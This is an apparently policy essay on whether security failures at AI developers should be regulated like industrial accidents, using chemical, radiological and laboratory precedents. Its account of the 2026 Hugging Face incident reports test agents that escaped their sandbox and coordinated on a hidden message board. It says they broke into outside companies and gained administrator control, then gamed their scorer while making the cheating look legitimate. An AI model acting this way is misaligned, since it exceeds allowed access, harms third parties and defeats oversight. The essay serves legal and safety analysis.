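# Treating security failures at AI developers as industrial accidents: fines, clean-up duties and liability

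## Security failures at AI developers and the rules for industrial accidents

Chemical works, oil platforms and nuclear power stations operate under an industrial-accident regime, a set of rules that don't apply to most businesses. A failure at such a site can kill or poison people who live nearby and had no say in how it was run, so the law imposes safety duties on the operator before anything goes wrong. After an accident, the operator has to report it and investigators look for the cause. The operator also faces fines, the cost of the clean-up and claims from the injured.

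Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) also hold things that can harm outsiders if someone copies or corrupts them, or if they get loose. In July 2026, AI systems that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing got out of their test environment and spent about two and a half days inside another company's computers. Nobody was physically harmed, but the episode is a reason to ask whether a serious security failure at an AI developer belongs in the same legal category as an explosion or a spill. A security failure here means a lapse that lets someone or something obtain, alter, copy or misuse a developer's models, data or computers without permission.

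### What a developer has to protect

The debate is mostly about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, though each law sets its own threshold for who counts. Their most sensitive asset is the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Weights are stored as files, so anyone who copies them and has enough computing power can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

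Training data matter because someone who tampers with them can plant behaviour that shows up in the model only much later, and because they may include personal or licensed material. Customer data are the conversations, documents and source code that people and firms send to a model. Research computers run the training and hold the credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) that open most of the company's other systems. Developers use test environments to find out what an unreleased model can do, including things they would never let a customer's copy do, such as breaking into computers. These environments are usually sandboxes, which are isolated virtual machines with little or no internet access.

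Security can fail through outside intrusion, when criminals, foreign states or uninvited researchers break in, often through a supplier. It can also fail through insider theft, when an employee or contractor misuses access that the job requires. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft for taking thousands of pages about the company's AI technology. A third type is containment failure, when the developer's own AI system acts outside the environment meant to confine it. The system may then break into a company that has never dealt with the developer.

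### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-documented containment failure affected Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls it the first known autonomous cyber incident carried out by systems not yet available to the public.

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an AI agent (a model that can take actions on a computer by itself) a program with a flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden answer. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that some may have no known solution. An unreleased research model, comparable in scale to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out most of the activity that followed.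 *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of it. The models ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products because the company wanted to learn what they were capable of. Their sandboxes had no internet access, only a connection to an internal service that supplied software packages.

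That service was the weak point, and its problems had begun two months earlier. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note on the service asking other agents for a missing file. Others found the note and began to use the service as a message board. By 26 May an agent had reached the internet through it. In late May an OpenAI team saw signs of both the message board and the internet access. On 4 July heavy agent traffic took the service down. Security staff opened an incident the next day, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board. The people leading the response did not realise that the board had existed or understand what it meant, and OpenAI let the tests resume.

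On 8 July the agents set up a new board and got back onto the internet. The next day one of them took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud provider, and the agents used it as a base. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, confirmed that a customer had been a victim. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet. On 11 July agents used these and previously unknown software flaws to enter Hugging Face's production systems, the live machines that serve its users. By 12 July they had administrator-level control of several groups of servers. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. The agents then returned to OpenAI's own networks and by 19 July had full administrator access to one of its research clusters.

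OpenAI gave two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, about 1,300 agent transcripts. Greenblatt, of Redwood, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 of them joined the attack. (An agent here is one running copy of a model in its own sandbox, so hundreds of agents can share the same weights.) The agents exchanged some 70,000 messages (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The groups took no payment, but their agreement with OpenAI confined them to the agents' behaviour in that week. They did not assess how far the intruders got, how good the safeguards were or whether OpenAI had investigated itself properly. Outside research therefore supports the number of agents involved, but much of the rest still depends on what OpenAI and Hugging Face have published.

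Accounts of how long the attack lasted differ because they time different things. Hugging Face's reconstruction, reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions over about four and a half days, from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, including the preparation at Modal. The activity inside Hugging Face's own systems lasted about two and a half days, and Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected its wording to distinguish the two periods. Someone interested in OpenAI's conduct might count from 26 May, when the first unauthorised internet access occurred, to 19 July, when OpenAI began shutting the tests down. By that measure, containment was failing, on and off, for nearly eight weeks.

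Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, from a cluster of security alerts, which it uses a language model to sort (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). When it went public on 16 July, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not whose they were. OpenAI got in touch the next day, Forlini writes, as a customer asking whether its own data had been exposed. On 19 July an alert about odd activity involving OpenAI's credentials led the company to the agents. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from a talk that OpenAI staff gave in August. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found in its investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them, and OpenAI realised that the intruder was its own test. OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July.

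OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, and the alarm was linked to the attack only after Hugging Face answered OpenAI. OpenAI had tools that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not switched them on for these tests. The company estimates that the current version of these tools would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

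Nobody told the agents to attack anyone. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, but METR and Redwood, which had access to the agents' reasoning, concluded that they broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. METR and Redwood also concluded that the agents had worked out within four hours how to produce the answers without solving the tasks, and then spent most of their effort making the cheating look legitimate. OpenAI says its scorer never made the check the agents were guarding against, so the intrusion did not raise their scores.

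News reports repeatedly say that the agents reached five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related test. Dubach points out that this figure counts customer content and is a poor measure of how far the agents got. They also read internal datasets and records of search queries, and collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts, code repositories and the company's messaging platform. Some Sol agents copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models or the software packages it distributes.

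The damage was mostly extra work for Hugging Face, which had to rebuild compromised machines, replace credentials, hire forensic specialists and report the matter to the police. It also advised its users to change their access tokens. Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited and note that nobody was physically injured, which is part of why they doubt that state law obliged OpenAI to report the incident. Their account of the harm is fair, but it omits that the agents had administrator-level control inside a platform from which much of the AI industry downloads its models. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot", and safety engineers would record it both as a modest accident and as a near miss, meaning an event that could have caused serious harm but did not.

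The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing. The company had publicly disclosed 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

### Other breaches, and whether anyone has stolen frontier weights

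OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. At the end of July, Anthropic announced that systems under test had broken into three outside companies earlier in the year without anyone noticing, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other* (2026) reported. Anthropic's instructions had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding with the partner that ran the test environment, according to Capacity's *How Anthropic AI was able to hack three companies*. OpenAI's agents had to break through a barrier, whereas Anthropic and its partner were each mistaken about whether one existed. A rule requiring stronger sandboxes would do something about the first problem but very little about the second.

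Outside criminals twice breached Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 Fireworks found that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. On 23 October attackers breached a cloud provider that hosted its development machines, and a day later they used that access to reach Fireworks itself (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). The attackers got account and billing records, credentials, datasets and, for a limited set of customers, incomplete models. Published accounts disagree about which breach exposed the model files. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) links them to the first, and KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) links them to the second.

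Much of the harm landed on Fireworks' customers. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, traces three cases:

- At Uber, an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data, and Uber's alerts never went off.
- At Cursor, which makes a coding tool, a key issued to Fireworks opened a store of agent records, and credentials inside those records led to a tampered software extension in Cursor's marketplace.
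- At Notion, which makes workplace software, the exposed data included transcripts of customers' chats with its AI.

KIberblick adds that Fireworks had kept some data despite promising Notion by contract to keep none. Less than 1 per cent of Notion's workspaces were affected, according to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026). Notion contacted the affected customers on 9 November, sixteen days after the second breach. Fireworks is a supplier and does not train frontier models, so a law that covered only frontier developers would not apply to it.

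In October, AI agents from Cathedral, a security start-up, got into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours, according to Chowdhary (2026) in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*. They got in through third-party business software, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*. Anthropic confirmed limited access. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), the agents reached meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and internal messages, but Anthropic says they did not reach weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. The harm was slight, but the breach is more worrying as evidence about security, because Anthropic has every reason to guard its systems well and a start-up's software still got into the outer ones within half a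 day.

None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. The International AI Safety Report, a review by an international panel of experts, found no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025. The incomplete models at Fireworks belonged to its customers, and no account of the breach ties them to a frontier developer. OpenAI's agents had administrator access to a research cluster, but the company's published summary reports no copying of weights. The papers that Ding took from Google were about the company's computing systems. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online, but Meta itself had released them under licence to approved researchers days earlier.

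No theft has been confirmed, but some may have gone unnoticed or unreported. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and OpenAI took days to notice hundreds of its own agents at work in its infrastructure. A developer that does discover a theft has commercial reasons to keep quiet. As Arnold and Llerena read current state law, most of its reporting duties apply only after someone has actually been harmed.

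### How accident law works, and where it came from

The Seveso III directive, the European Union's main law on chemical accidents, identifies hazards in advance by listing dangerous substances with a threshold quantity for each. A site storing 30 tonnes of chlorine, for example, falls in the upper tier, which starts at 25 tonnes for that substance. Its operator must take all necessary measures to prevent a major accident, write a safety report showing how it will do so, and prepare an emergency plan.

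If chlorine escapes in a major accident, the operator must inform the authorities as soon as practicable and describe the circumstances, the substances involved and whatever it knows about the effects. The authorities then investigate the cause and make sure the operator takes remedial measures. National law sets the penalties. Many countries use the criminal courts for the worst cases. Elsewhere, and very often in the United States, the usual penalty is a civil one, which is a fine that a regulator or court can impose without a criminal conviction. The fine goes to the state rather than to the victims.

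Next, the operator pays to clean up the site. A separate EU directive of 2004 makes operators of listed hazardous activities pay to repair environmental damage, whether or not they were at fault. Finally, injured neighbours have to bring claims under national law. For some places and activities, they must prove negligence, meaning that the operator caused the harm by failing to take reasonable care. For others, strict liability applies, and the operator pays for the harm however careful it was.

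Much of this sequence accumulated after disasters, and no legislature designed it as a whole. On 1 June 1974 an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 workers. The operator had removed a cracked reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe. The only drawing of the pipe was a chalk sketch on the workshop floor. Two months later Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work Act, which was already in preparation. The Act requires employers to protect the public as well as their staff so far as is reasonably practicable. An expert committee set up after the explosion recommended that sites holding large amounts of dangerous substances be required to declare themselves to the authorities.

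In July 1976 a plant near Seveso, in northern Italy, released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic compound. The company took more than a week to confirm to the authorities what was in the cloud, and evacuation began only after sixteen days. The first Seveso directive, in 1982, addressed that failure by requiring operators to notify the authorities of their hazards, report major accidents, and tell people living nearby what to do in an emergency. Revisions in 1996 and 2012 added safety management systems, controls on building near hazardous sites, and wider public access to information.

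The worst of these accidents happened in Bhopal, India, in December 1984, when gas from a pesticide plant owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide killed several thousand people. In 1986 the US Congress gave communities a right to know which hazardous chemicals local plants held. After an explosion in Texas killed 23 workers in 1989, Congress ordered federal agencies to write accident-prevention rules and created the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates causes but cannot issue fines. The workplace regulator's 1992 process-safety standard requires plant operators to analyse what could go wrong, to review changes to equipment before making them, and to start investigating within 48 hours any incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release.

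Two of those requirements are relevant to the events of July 2026. The review of changes is meant to catch hazards like the temporary pipe at Flixborough. It might also have caught the decision to restart cyberattack tests on a newly rebuilt service before anyone understood why the old one had failed. The duty to investigate near misses would cover an intrusion that reached five datasets but could have gone much further.

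The parts of the accident regime come from different statutes, written decades apart and enforced by different regulators, so a legislature can adopt one without the others. California, New York and Illinois have already adopted the duty to report, which they apply to a defined set of "critical safety incidents" at frontier developers. Whether safety duties, independent investigation, fines, clean-up and compensation should also apply to AI developers has to be argued separately for each.

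## How well a security breach fits the accident model

Accident law took shape around events in which the operator's own activity is the cause, inspectors can measure the hazard beforehand, the damage appears near the site, and much of it can be repaired. A security breach at an AI developer differs on all four points, though how much depends on the breach. The biggest difference is who causes the event.

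### Whether a burgled company is a victim

The theft of model weights differs from a valve failure at a chemical works because it is a crime committed by someone else. The developer is the first victim, as Google was in the Ding case. Fining the developer as well looks like fining a householder for being burgled, and it looks harsher still if the thief works for a foreign state.

This is a serious objection, but a developer can be the thief's victim and still owe something to everyone the stolen property might hurt. A householder whose dynamite is stolen from an unlocked shed has endangered other people, unlike one whose television is stolen. Courts have had to decide cases in which dangerous property was left unsecured and stolen.

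On 7 December 1973, about 80,000 pounds of explosives blew up in a storage magazine on the northern edge of Anchorage, Alaska. The blast damaged buildings within two miles and a few farther away. Four young men had broken in and set a charge. They had apparently stolen explosives from the site a day or two earlier and wanted to hide the theft. Insurers and others seeking compensation for the property damage sued the chemical company du Pont, which leased the magazine from the federal government, and Yukon Equipment, which ran it.

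The companies had a respectable defence, since the magazine stood on federal land set aside for storing explosives, some 3,800 feet from the nearest building used for anything else, and apparently complied with the federal rules on location. The Supreme Court of Alaska held them liable anyway in *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co.* (1978). It applied absolute liability, an older name for strict liability, reasoning that a business which stores explosives for its own benefit should bear the loss, rather than neighbours whose only connection with the business is the damage they suffered.

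The companies also argued that the thieves' act was a superseding cause, meaning a later event so extraordinary that it relieves the original party of responsibility. The court rejected this for two reasons. First, the companies knew that intruders had broken into their magazines at least six times before, mostly to steal explosives, and thieves who destroy a building to cover their tracks are not rare enough to count as extraordinary. Second, an explosion at the site was exactly the harm that made the storage dangerous, and the companies did not need to foresee how it would happen. One judge would have weighed the circumstances of each site instead of applying a blanket rule to explosives, but he agreed that the thieves' act did not excuse the companies.

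The earlier break-ins have parallels at AI companies. *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had first reached the internet without permission in May, before the Hugging Face intrusion, and that the company has since acknowledged it should have responded faster to some early signs. OpenAI had called the intrusion "unprecedented" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). Fireworks AI suffered its second breach within weeks of discovering the first. Under the Alaska court's reasoning, neither company could easily call the later event extraordinary.

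The ruling is less helpful for stolen weights. The thieves blew up the magazine on site, so the court never had to decide who would have been liable if they had robbed a bank in another city with the explosives they had already taken. Stolen weights resemble those missing explosives. A claimant could reply that weights are dangerous because whoever obtains them can misuse them, just as dynamite is dangerous because it can explode. A court might accept that, but it would be going further than Alaska's did, without the century of decisions on explosives that the Alaska court could rely on.

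### The caesium machine at Goiânia

In Goiânia, in central Brazil, the harm did happen away from where the dangerous object was kept. In 1972 a private clinic there bought a radiotherapy machine containing radioactive caesium-137, with the national nuclear commission's approval. By 1987 the clinic had moved out and left the machine behind, and the state's pension and welfare institute had bought the land. In May of that year, a former partner in the clinic ordered the building demolished without mentioning what was inside, according to *A responsabilidade civil ambiental em um contexto histórico do acidente radiológico* (Silveira, 2021).

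On 13 September two waste-paper collectors went into the ruin and carried off the part that held the caesium. They broke it open with a hammer. A scrap dealer bought the pieces, found that the powder glowed blue, and showed it to his family. His wife took some of it to the health authorities on 28 September, after people around her had been ill for days. She, her six-year-old niece and two of the dealer's young employees died in October.

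In the main civil suit, prosecutors sued the people and public bodies that had owned, housed or supervised the machine, but not the two collectors. Within a month of the theft, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that three doctors who owned the clinic faced criminal charges carrying two to eight years in prison. Federal prosecutors said in their closing argument (MPF, 1989) that the clinic's physicist had visited the old building in July 1987, two months before the theft, and found the door of the treatment bunker open and the machine lying among rubbish and excrement. The case ended in a conviction, but Pozzobon, who studied the criminal responsibility of the organisations involved, finds that none of them received any effective punishment.

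Accounts conflict on whether the owners had warned the nuclear commission. The original indictment, MPF (1987), accuses them of abandoning the machine without telling the commission. An encyclopaedia article, *Goiânia accident*, says they wrote the commission several letters about the danger, explaining that a court order prevented them from removing the machine. If the letters existed, the commission shares the blame.

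The civil courts did hold public bodies liable. In 2000 a federal judge ordered the nuclear commission to pay compensation, but dropped the three doctors from the suit because nobody had shown grounds for holding the clinic's owners personally liable for its conduct. Silveira writes that the judge also released the federal government because it had handed supervision to the commission. Justice Herman Benjamin of Brazil's Superior Court of Justice (STJ), however, held that the federal government had a duty to inspect radiotherapy equipment, and that inspection would have allowed someone to remove the capsule safely.

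Goiânia therefore supports the idea that custody of a dangerous thing brings responsibility for what other people do with it, even after they take it elsewhere. But the facts were very unfavourable to the custodian, because the clinic had abandoned its machine and the collectors did not know what they were handling. A developer that locks up its weights and loses them to a skilled and malicious intruder is in a much better position. The closer equivalent in AI would be a copy of a powerful model forgotten on an old server, or left with a supplier that nobody had checked.

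### When an attacker breaks the chain of causation

Neither case settles what should happen when the keeper takes care and a determined attacker still gets through. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) approach that question using a distinction from aviation and nuclear engineering. Safety work tries to stop a system from harming the people around it, usually by accident, while security work protects the system from deliberate attack.

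Qi and colleagues compare two companies. An American court could find the first liable because it puts no safeguards on its model, the model fails, and someone gets hurt. The second follows best practice, but users deliberately get round its safeguards and do harm with the model. In that case, the attack may break the causal link between the company and the harm. The example is about users who trick a model into giving forbidden answers, but a developer whose weights had been stolen would make the same argument.

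Part of the argument is that a free and deliberate crime looks like the real cause of whatever follows it. That shouldn't count for much where the precaution exists because of criminals. The only purpose of guarding model weights is to keep criminals from getting them, and a company that guards them badly has failed at that. *Yukon* supports this conclusion.

A negligence claim needs a standard to judge the company by, and Qi and colleagues note that the industry has no settled practice for stopping attacks on language models. A developer can therefore argue that nobody knows what reasonable care would have been, and a judge may well agree. Duties written in advance would remove much of this difficulty, since a company that broke a clear rule could not claim that the standard was unclear. They would also protect a developer that followed the rule. If someone still stole that developer's model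 weights, a negligence claim against it would probably fail, and it could be held liable only under strict liability.

### Pirbright, an escape without a thief

The objection that the developer is itself the victim of a crime does not apply to a containment failure, because no one has broken in. The nearest precedent is an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious infection of livestock, that began in southern England in August 2007. The virus came from a site at Pirbright in Surrey that the Institute for Animal Health, a publicly funded laboratory, shared with Merial, a private company that grew large volumes of the virus to make vaccine.

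On 3 August 2007, tests confirmed foot and mouth disease in cattle on a farm. By the next day, scientists had identified the strain, and the only known site in the country that held it was near the farm. *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007* (Anderson, 2008), a review for the prime minister, reports that investigators concluded that the virus had most likely leaked from the site's drains into the soil, and that vehicles had then carried it towards the farm.

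The official who licensed the site already suspected that live virus was getting into the drains. He trusted a chemical treatment further along to kill it, although the treatment was a stopgap for a heat-treatment plant that had been out of service since 2003. His superiors didn't know about this. Anderson found "a creeping degradation of standards" that many people had come to accept.

The disease reached eight farms. The government department responsible put its own costs, which taxpayers met, at £47 million. It put the livestock industry's at £100 million, because restrictions on moving and exporting animals applied far beyond Surrey. Farmers whose herds had to be slaughtered sued and reached a settlement, but others, whose animals had stayed healthy but could not be moved or sold, got nothing. According to Old Square Chambers' *D Pride & Partners v. Institute for Animal Health* (2009),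 a summary by the chambers of the institute's own barristers, the judge reasoned that these losses resulted from the government's restrictions and only indirectly from the virus, and that if the farmers could recover them, so could hauliers, slaughterhouses and auctioneers.

Nobody was punished for the outbreak. Farmers Weekly's *No prosecutions over foot-and-mouth outbreak* reports that Surrey County Council, which enforced the licences, considered prosecuting but could not prove which of the two laboratories was responsible. According to Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007), the safety regulator thought it likely that live virus had entered the drains from Merial's side but would not say so for certain. In Country Life's *Foot & Mouth*, the council's trading standards manager, Peter Denard, asked the government to make a single laboratory accountable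 on shared sites. A conviction would have changed little, because the maximum fine for breaching a licence was £5,000, or about £1 for every £29,000 of estimated losses. The public laboratory, now called the Pirbright Institute, later paid a £22,000 fine for breaches that released no virus.

The government insisted on better drains before Merial could restart, and this part of the response worked. On 19 November a faulty valve at Merial's plant released virus into the drainage system again, but this time the drains contained it. The two laboratories were still not communicating properly, and the institute told Anderson that nobody had informed it that production had resumed.

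Much of what happened at Pirbright resembles what happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In both places, staff had noticed a weakness that the people in charge hadn't grasped. Both also gave the all-clear too early. British officials declared the outbreak over on 8 September and confirmed a new case four days later, while OpenAI's agents were back on the internet within days of the rebuild that was supposed to have fixed the problem. The difficulty of assigning blame at Pirbright could also recur. Anthropic and the partner that ran its tests both helped leave the internet connection open, and a prosecutor who had to choose between them might reach the same outcome as Surrey's council.

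The comparison is limited because OpenAI's agents searched for a weakness, whereas a virus leaks through whatever crack a pipe happens to have. Qi and colleagues point out that a fault which chance would trigger once in a million times may be one that an attacker can trigger every time. The same is true of a capable agent inside the sandbox. A developer testing such a system therefore needs defences strong enough to stop a hostile intruder, even though it can't blame an intruder if they fail.

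### Measuring the hazard

Inspectors can weigh explosives and list dangerous viruses by category. The radioactivity of the source at Goiânia was known to be 50.9 terabecquerels, according to RT Medical's *The Goiânia Radiological Accident with Cesium-137*. The size of a model's file doesn't show how much harm someone could do with it. Tests of what a model can do are a better guide, but they measure its performance only at the time of testing and with the tools the testers gave it. A thief might get more out of the same weights by using better tools or training the model further. The danger can also shrink, because a stolen model adds little once anyone can download one just as good. A threshold for AI models would therefore need constant revision, whereas one for chlorine can stay the same for decades.

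The likelihood of an event is even harder to estimate. Accidents of a given type happen at fairly steady rates, so an operator can base estimates on past failures of similar valves and pipes. Attackers change their methods as defences change, so Qi and colleagues say that security specialists plan for the worst case and rely less on probabilities. But estimates in older industries are less exact than this contrast suggests. A model prepared for the British government in 2005 estimated that an average small outbreak of foot-and-mouth would affect six farms and cost £20 million. The Pirbright outbreak affected eight farms and cost about seven times as much, although the two totals may not cover the same things.

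### Finding the harm and stopping it

The Anchorage blast left a circle of broken buildings that was easy to map. At Goiânia the caesium had passed through many hands, but the authorities could find it with instruments, and they evacuated whole blocks and demolished houses. Foot-and-mouth was harder because the virus multiplies in every animal it infects. But it also picks up small genetic changes as it spreads, which scientists used to reconstruct its route from farm to farm. Their analysis predicted an infected farm that nobody had yet found and ruled out a second escape from the laboratories. The country regained its disease-free status in February 2008.

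Stolen weights can multiply as the virus did, but they produce no visible sign comparable to the sick animals that revealed the outbreak. Someone who loses money to a fraud planned with the help of a stolen copy will see only the fraud. At Hugging Face, the intruders left thousands of traces, and identifying them still took OpenAI's help. A thief has no reason to give such help. Unless the harm can be traced to the stolen weights, an injured person cannot show which developer's lapse led to the injury, and a regulator cannot add up the harm the breach caused.

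No accident can be wholly undone, as the four deaths at Goiânia show, but most physical releases eventually end. Chlorine disperses, and caesium-137 loses half its radioactivity about every thirty years. A copied file does not decay, and deleting one copy leaves the others intact, so any clean-up could only limit what people do with the remaining copies.

A containment failure is more manageable as long as the developer can still switch the system off. OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and reached hundreds of stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). Those numbers are large, but engineers can rebuild servers and replace passwords. If an agent copied its own weights to computers outside the company, the developer would face all the difficulties of a theft.

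### Which breaches fit

Containment failures fit the accident model best. The developer creates the hazard, decides when to run the test and keeps the records, and it can usually work out whom its system harmed. A law on these failures could closely follow the rules for pathogen laboratories if it named one responsible party for each test and set a heavier penalty than £5,000.

Break-ins at companies that hold customers' data fit the accident model fairly well. Criminals cause them, but Uber, Cursor and Notion could each identify what had gone wrong in their own systems. A company that suffers a second breach soon after a first is in much the same position as the owners of the Anchorage explosives magazine. Insider theft fits about as well, since the company chooses whom to trust with access. Tampering with training data fits worse, because the planted behaviour may not appear until long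 after anyone could determine when it was introduced.

The accident model works well for preventing the theft of frontier weights but badly for dealing with the consequences. Nobody can recall stolen copies, which is a strong reason to impose duties in advance. But the later stages of the accident regime depend on finding the damage and tracing it to its source, which may never happen with stolen weights. A regulator would often have to penalise the security lapse without waiting for proof of harm. The £22,000 fine at Pirbright is a better precedent for this than anything that followed the outbreak itself.

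## The security standard a developer would have to meet

Fining a company for a security lapse that harmed nobody is fair only if the company could have known beforehand what counted as a lapse. Without a prior standard, the regulator has to judge the company's security after a breach, when almost any intrusion looks preventable because investigators know how the intruder got in. A company that took great care and had bad luck might then be fined as much as one that took no care. Managers who expect a fine for any breach, however careful they have been, also have a strong reason to hide breaches.

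American courts have already dealt with this problem in ordinary data security. In 2008 and 2009, hackers broke into the hotel group Wyndham three times and took the payment details of more than 619,000 customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer regulator, sued under a statute that bans "unfair" business practices and doesn't mention computers. Wyndham replied that nobody had told it what security the law required. A federal appeals court rejected that defence in 2015, partly because the alleged failings were so basic, such as having no firewalls at critical points, and partly because the first two break-ins had warned the company.

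LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory, had more success in 2018, when another appeals court threw out an FTC order to set up a reasonable security programme because it gave a judge no definite standard to enforce. The FTC had issued the order after a file-sharing program on an employee's computer exposed data on 9,300 people. A vague duty may be enough to deal with gross carelessness, but it is a poor basis for judging an AI developer that has hundreds of security staff and still gets something wrong.

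### Fixed controls, goals and graded protection

The simplest kind of standard is a list of fixed controls. US rules on storing explosives require padlocks with at least five tumblers and a hardened shackle at least three-eighths of an inch thick, under a quarter-inch steel hood. An inspector can check these in a few minutes. A list for AI developers might require them to encrypt stored weights, give staff physical login keys, and block every route from a test sandbox to the internet. But attackers can read the list too, and it covers only the attacks foreseen when it was written. The Anchorage magazine, for example, was destroyed even though it followed the rules on location.

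The Seveso directive sets a goal and requires the operator to show how it will meet it. A chlorine works, for example, chooses its own valves. The authorities examine its safety report and must stop the site from operating if the safety measures are seriously deficient. This approach makes good use of the operator's knowledge of its own plant, but it needs officials who can judge whether the report's argument is sound. Seveso operators must review their reports at least every five years, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed, so AI developers would need a faster timetable.

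Rules for pathogens and nuclear material grade protection by hazard, requiring more where the danger is greater. An American laboratory that holds the most dangerous pathogens must have a security plan that sets protection according to the risk of the agent and how the laboratory uses it. For nuclear material, the grade depends largely on quantity, and two kilograms of plutonium is enough to put a site in the top category. Grading determines how much protection a site needs but not how the rules specify it, so a regulator can combine it with fixed controls or with a goal. The hard part for AI is the grading, since no simple measurement of a model corresponds to a weight of plutonium.

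Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, consider how specific the rules for frontier developers should be. Specific rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. High-level principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, under close supervision, while regulators urgently build their expertise, and then moving towards more specific rules. This advice depends on several assumptions, including that many safety practices are still new and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.

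Those assumptions hold less well for security than for the rest of AI safety. Banks and armies have long protected computer files, but nobody has decades of experience making a language model honest. A legislature could therefore write fixed controls from the start for familiar parts of security, such as credentials and network connections, and keep the goal-based approach for newer problems, such as confining an agent that is trying to escape.

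### RAND's five security levels

The best-known scale for grading the security of model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues for RAND, an American research institute. Each level corresponds to the kind of attacker that a developer's defences would probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Resources assumed for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
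| 2 | A professional hacker taking an opportunity | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or a disloyal insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable states, on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

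The report also lists 38 ways to steal weights and suggests controls for each level. Its recommendations include keeping fewer copies of the weights, letting fewer people access them, hardening the software staff use to work with them, and paying outsiders to attempt a theft. The report concluded that no company could yet reach level five and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies.

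A scale like this makes a legal duty much easier to state, because a law could require level three for one class of model and level four for a more dangerous class. A regulator could test a developer's claim to meet its level by hiring a team with roughly the stated resources. But the scale covers only the theft of weights, so a developer could meet the required level and still protect its customers' data poorly or run its tests in an insecure sandbox.

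The resource figures are also becoming outdated. They are based on skilled people doing most of the work, an assumption that Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic has already put in doubt. If agents can do much of what ten hackers did in 2024, one person with a modest budget may now be able to run an operation that once took a syndicate. A statute would work better if it specified the attacker's capabilities and left a regulator to update the figures.

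### What developers must do now

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act contains the broadest security duty now in force. It requires providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later.

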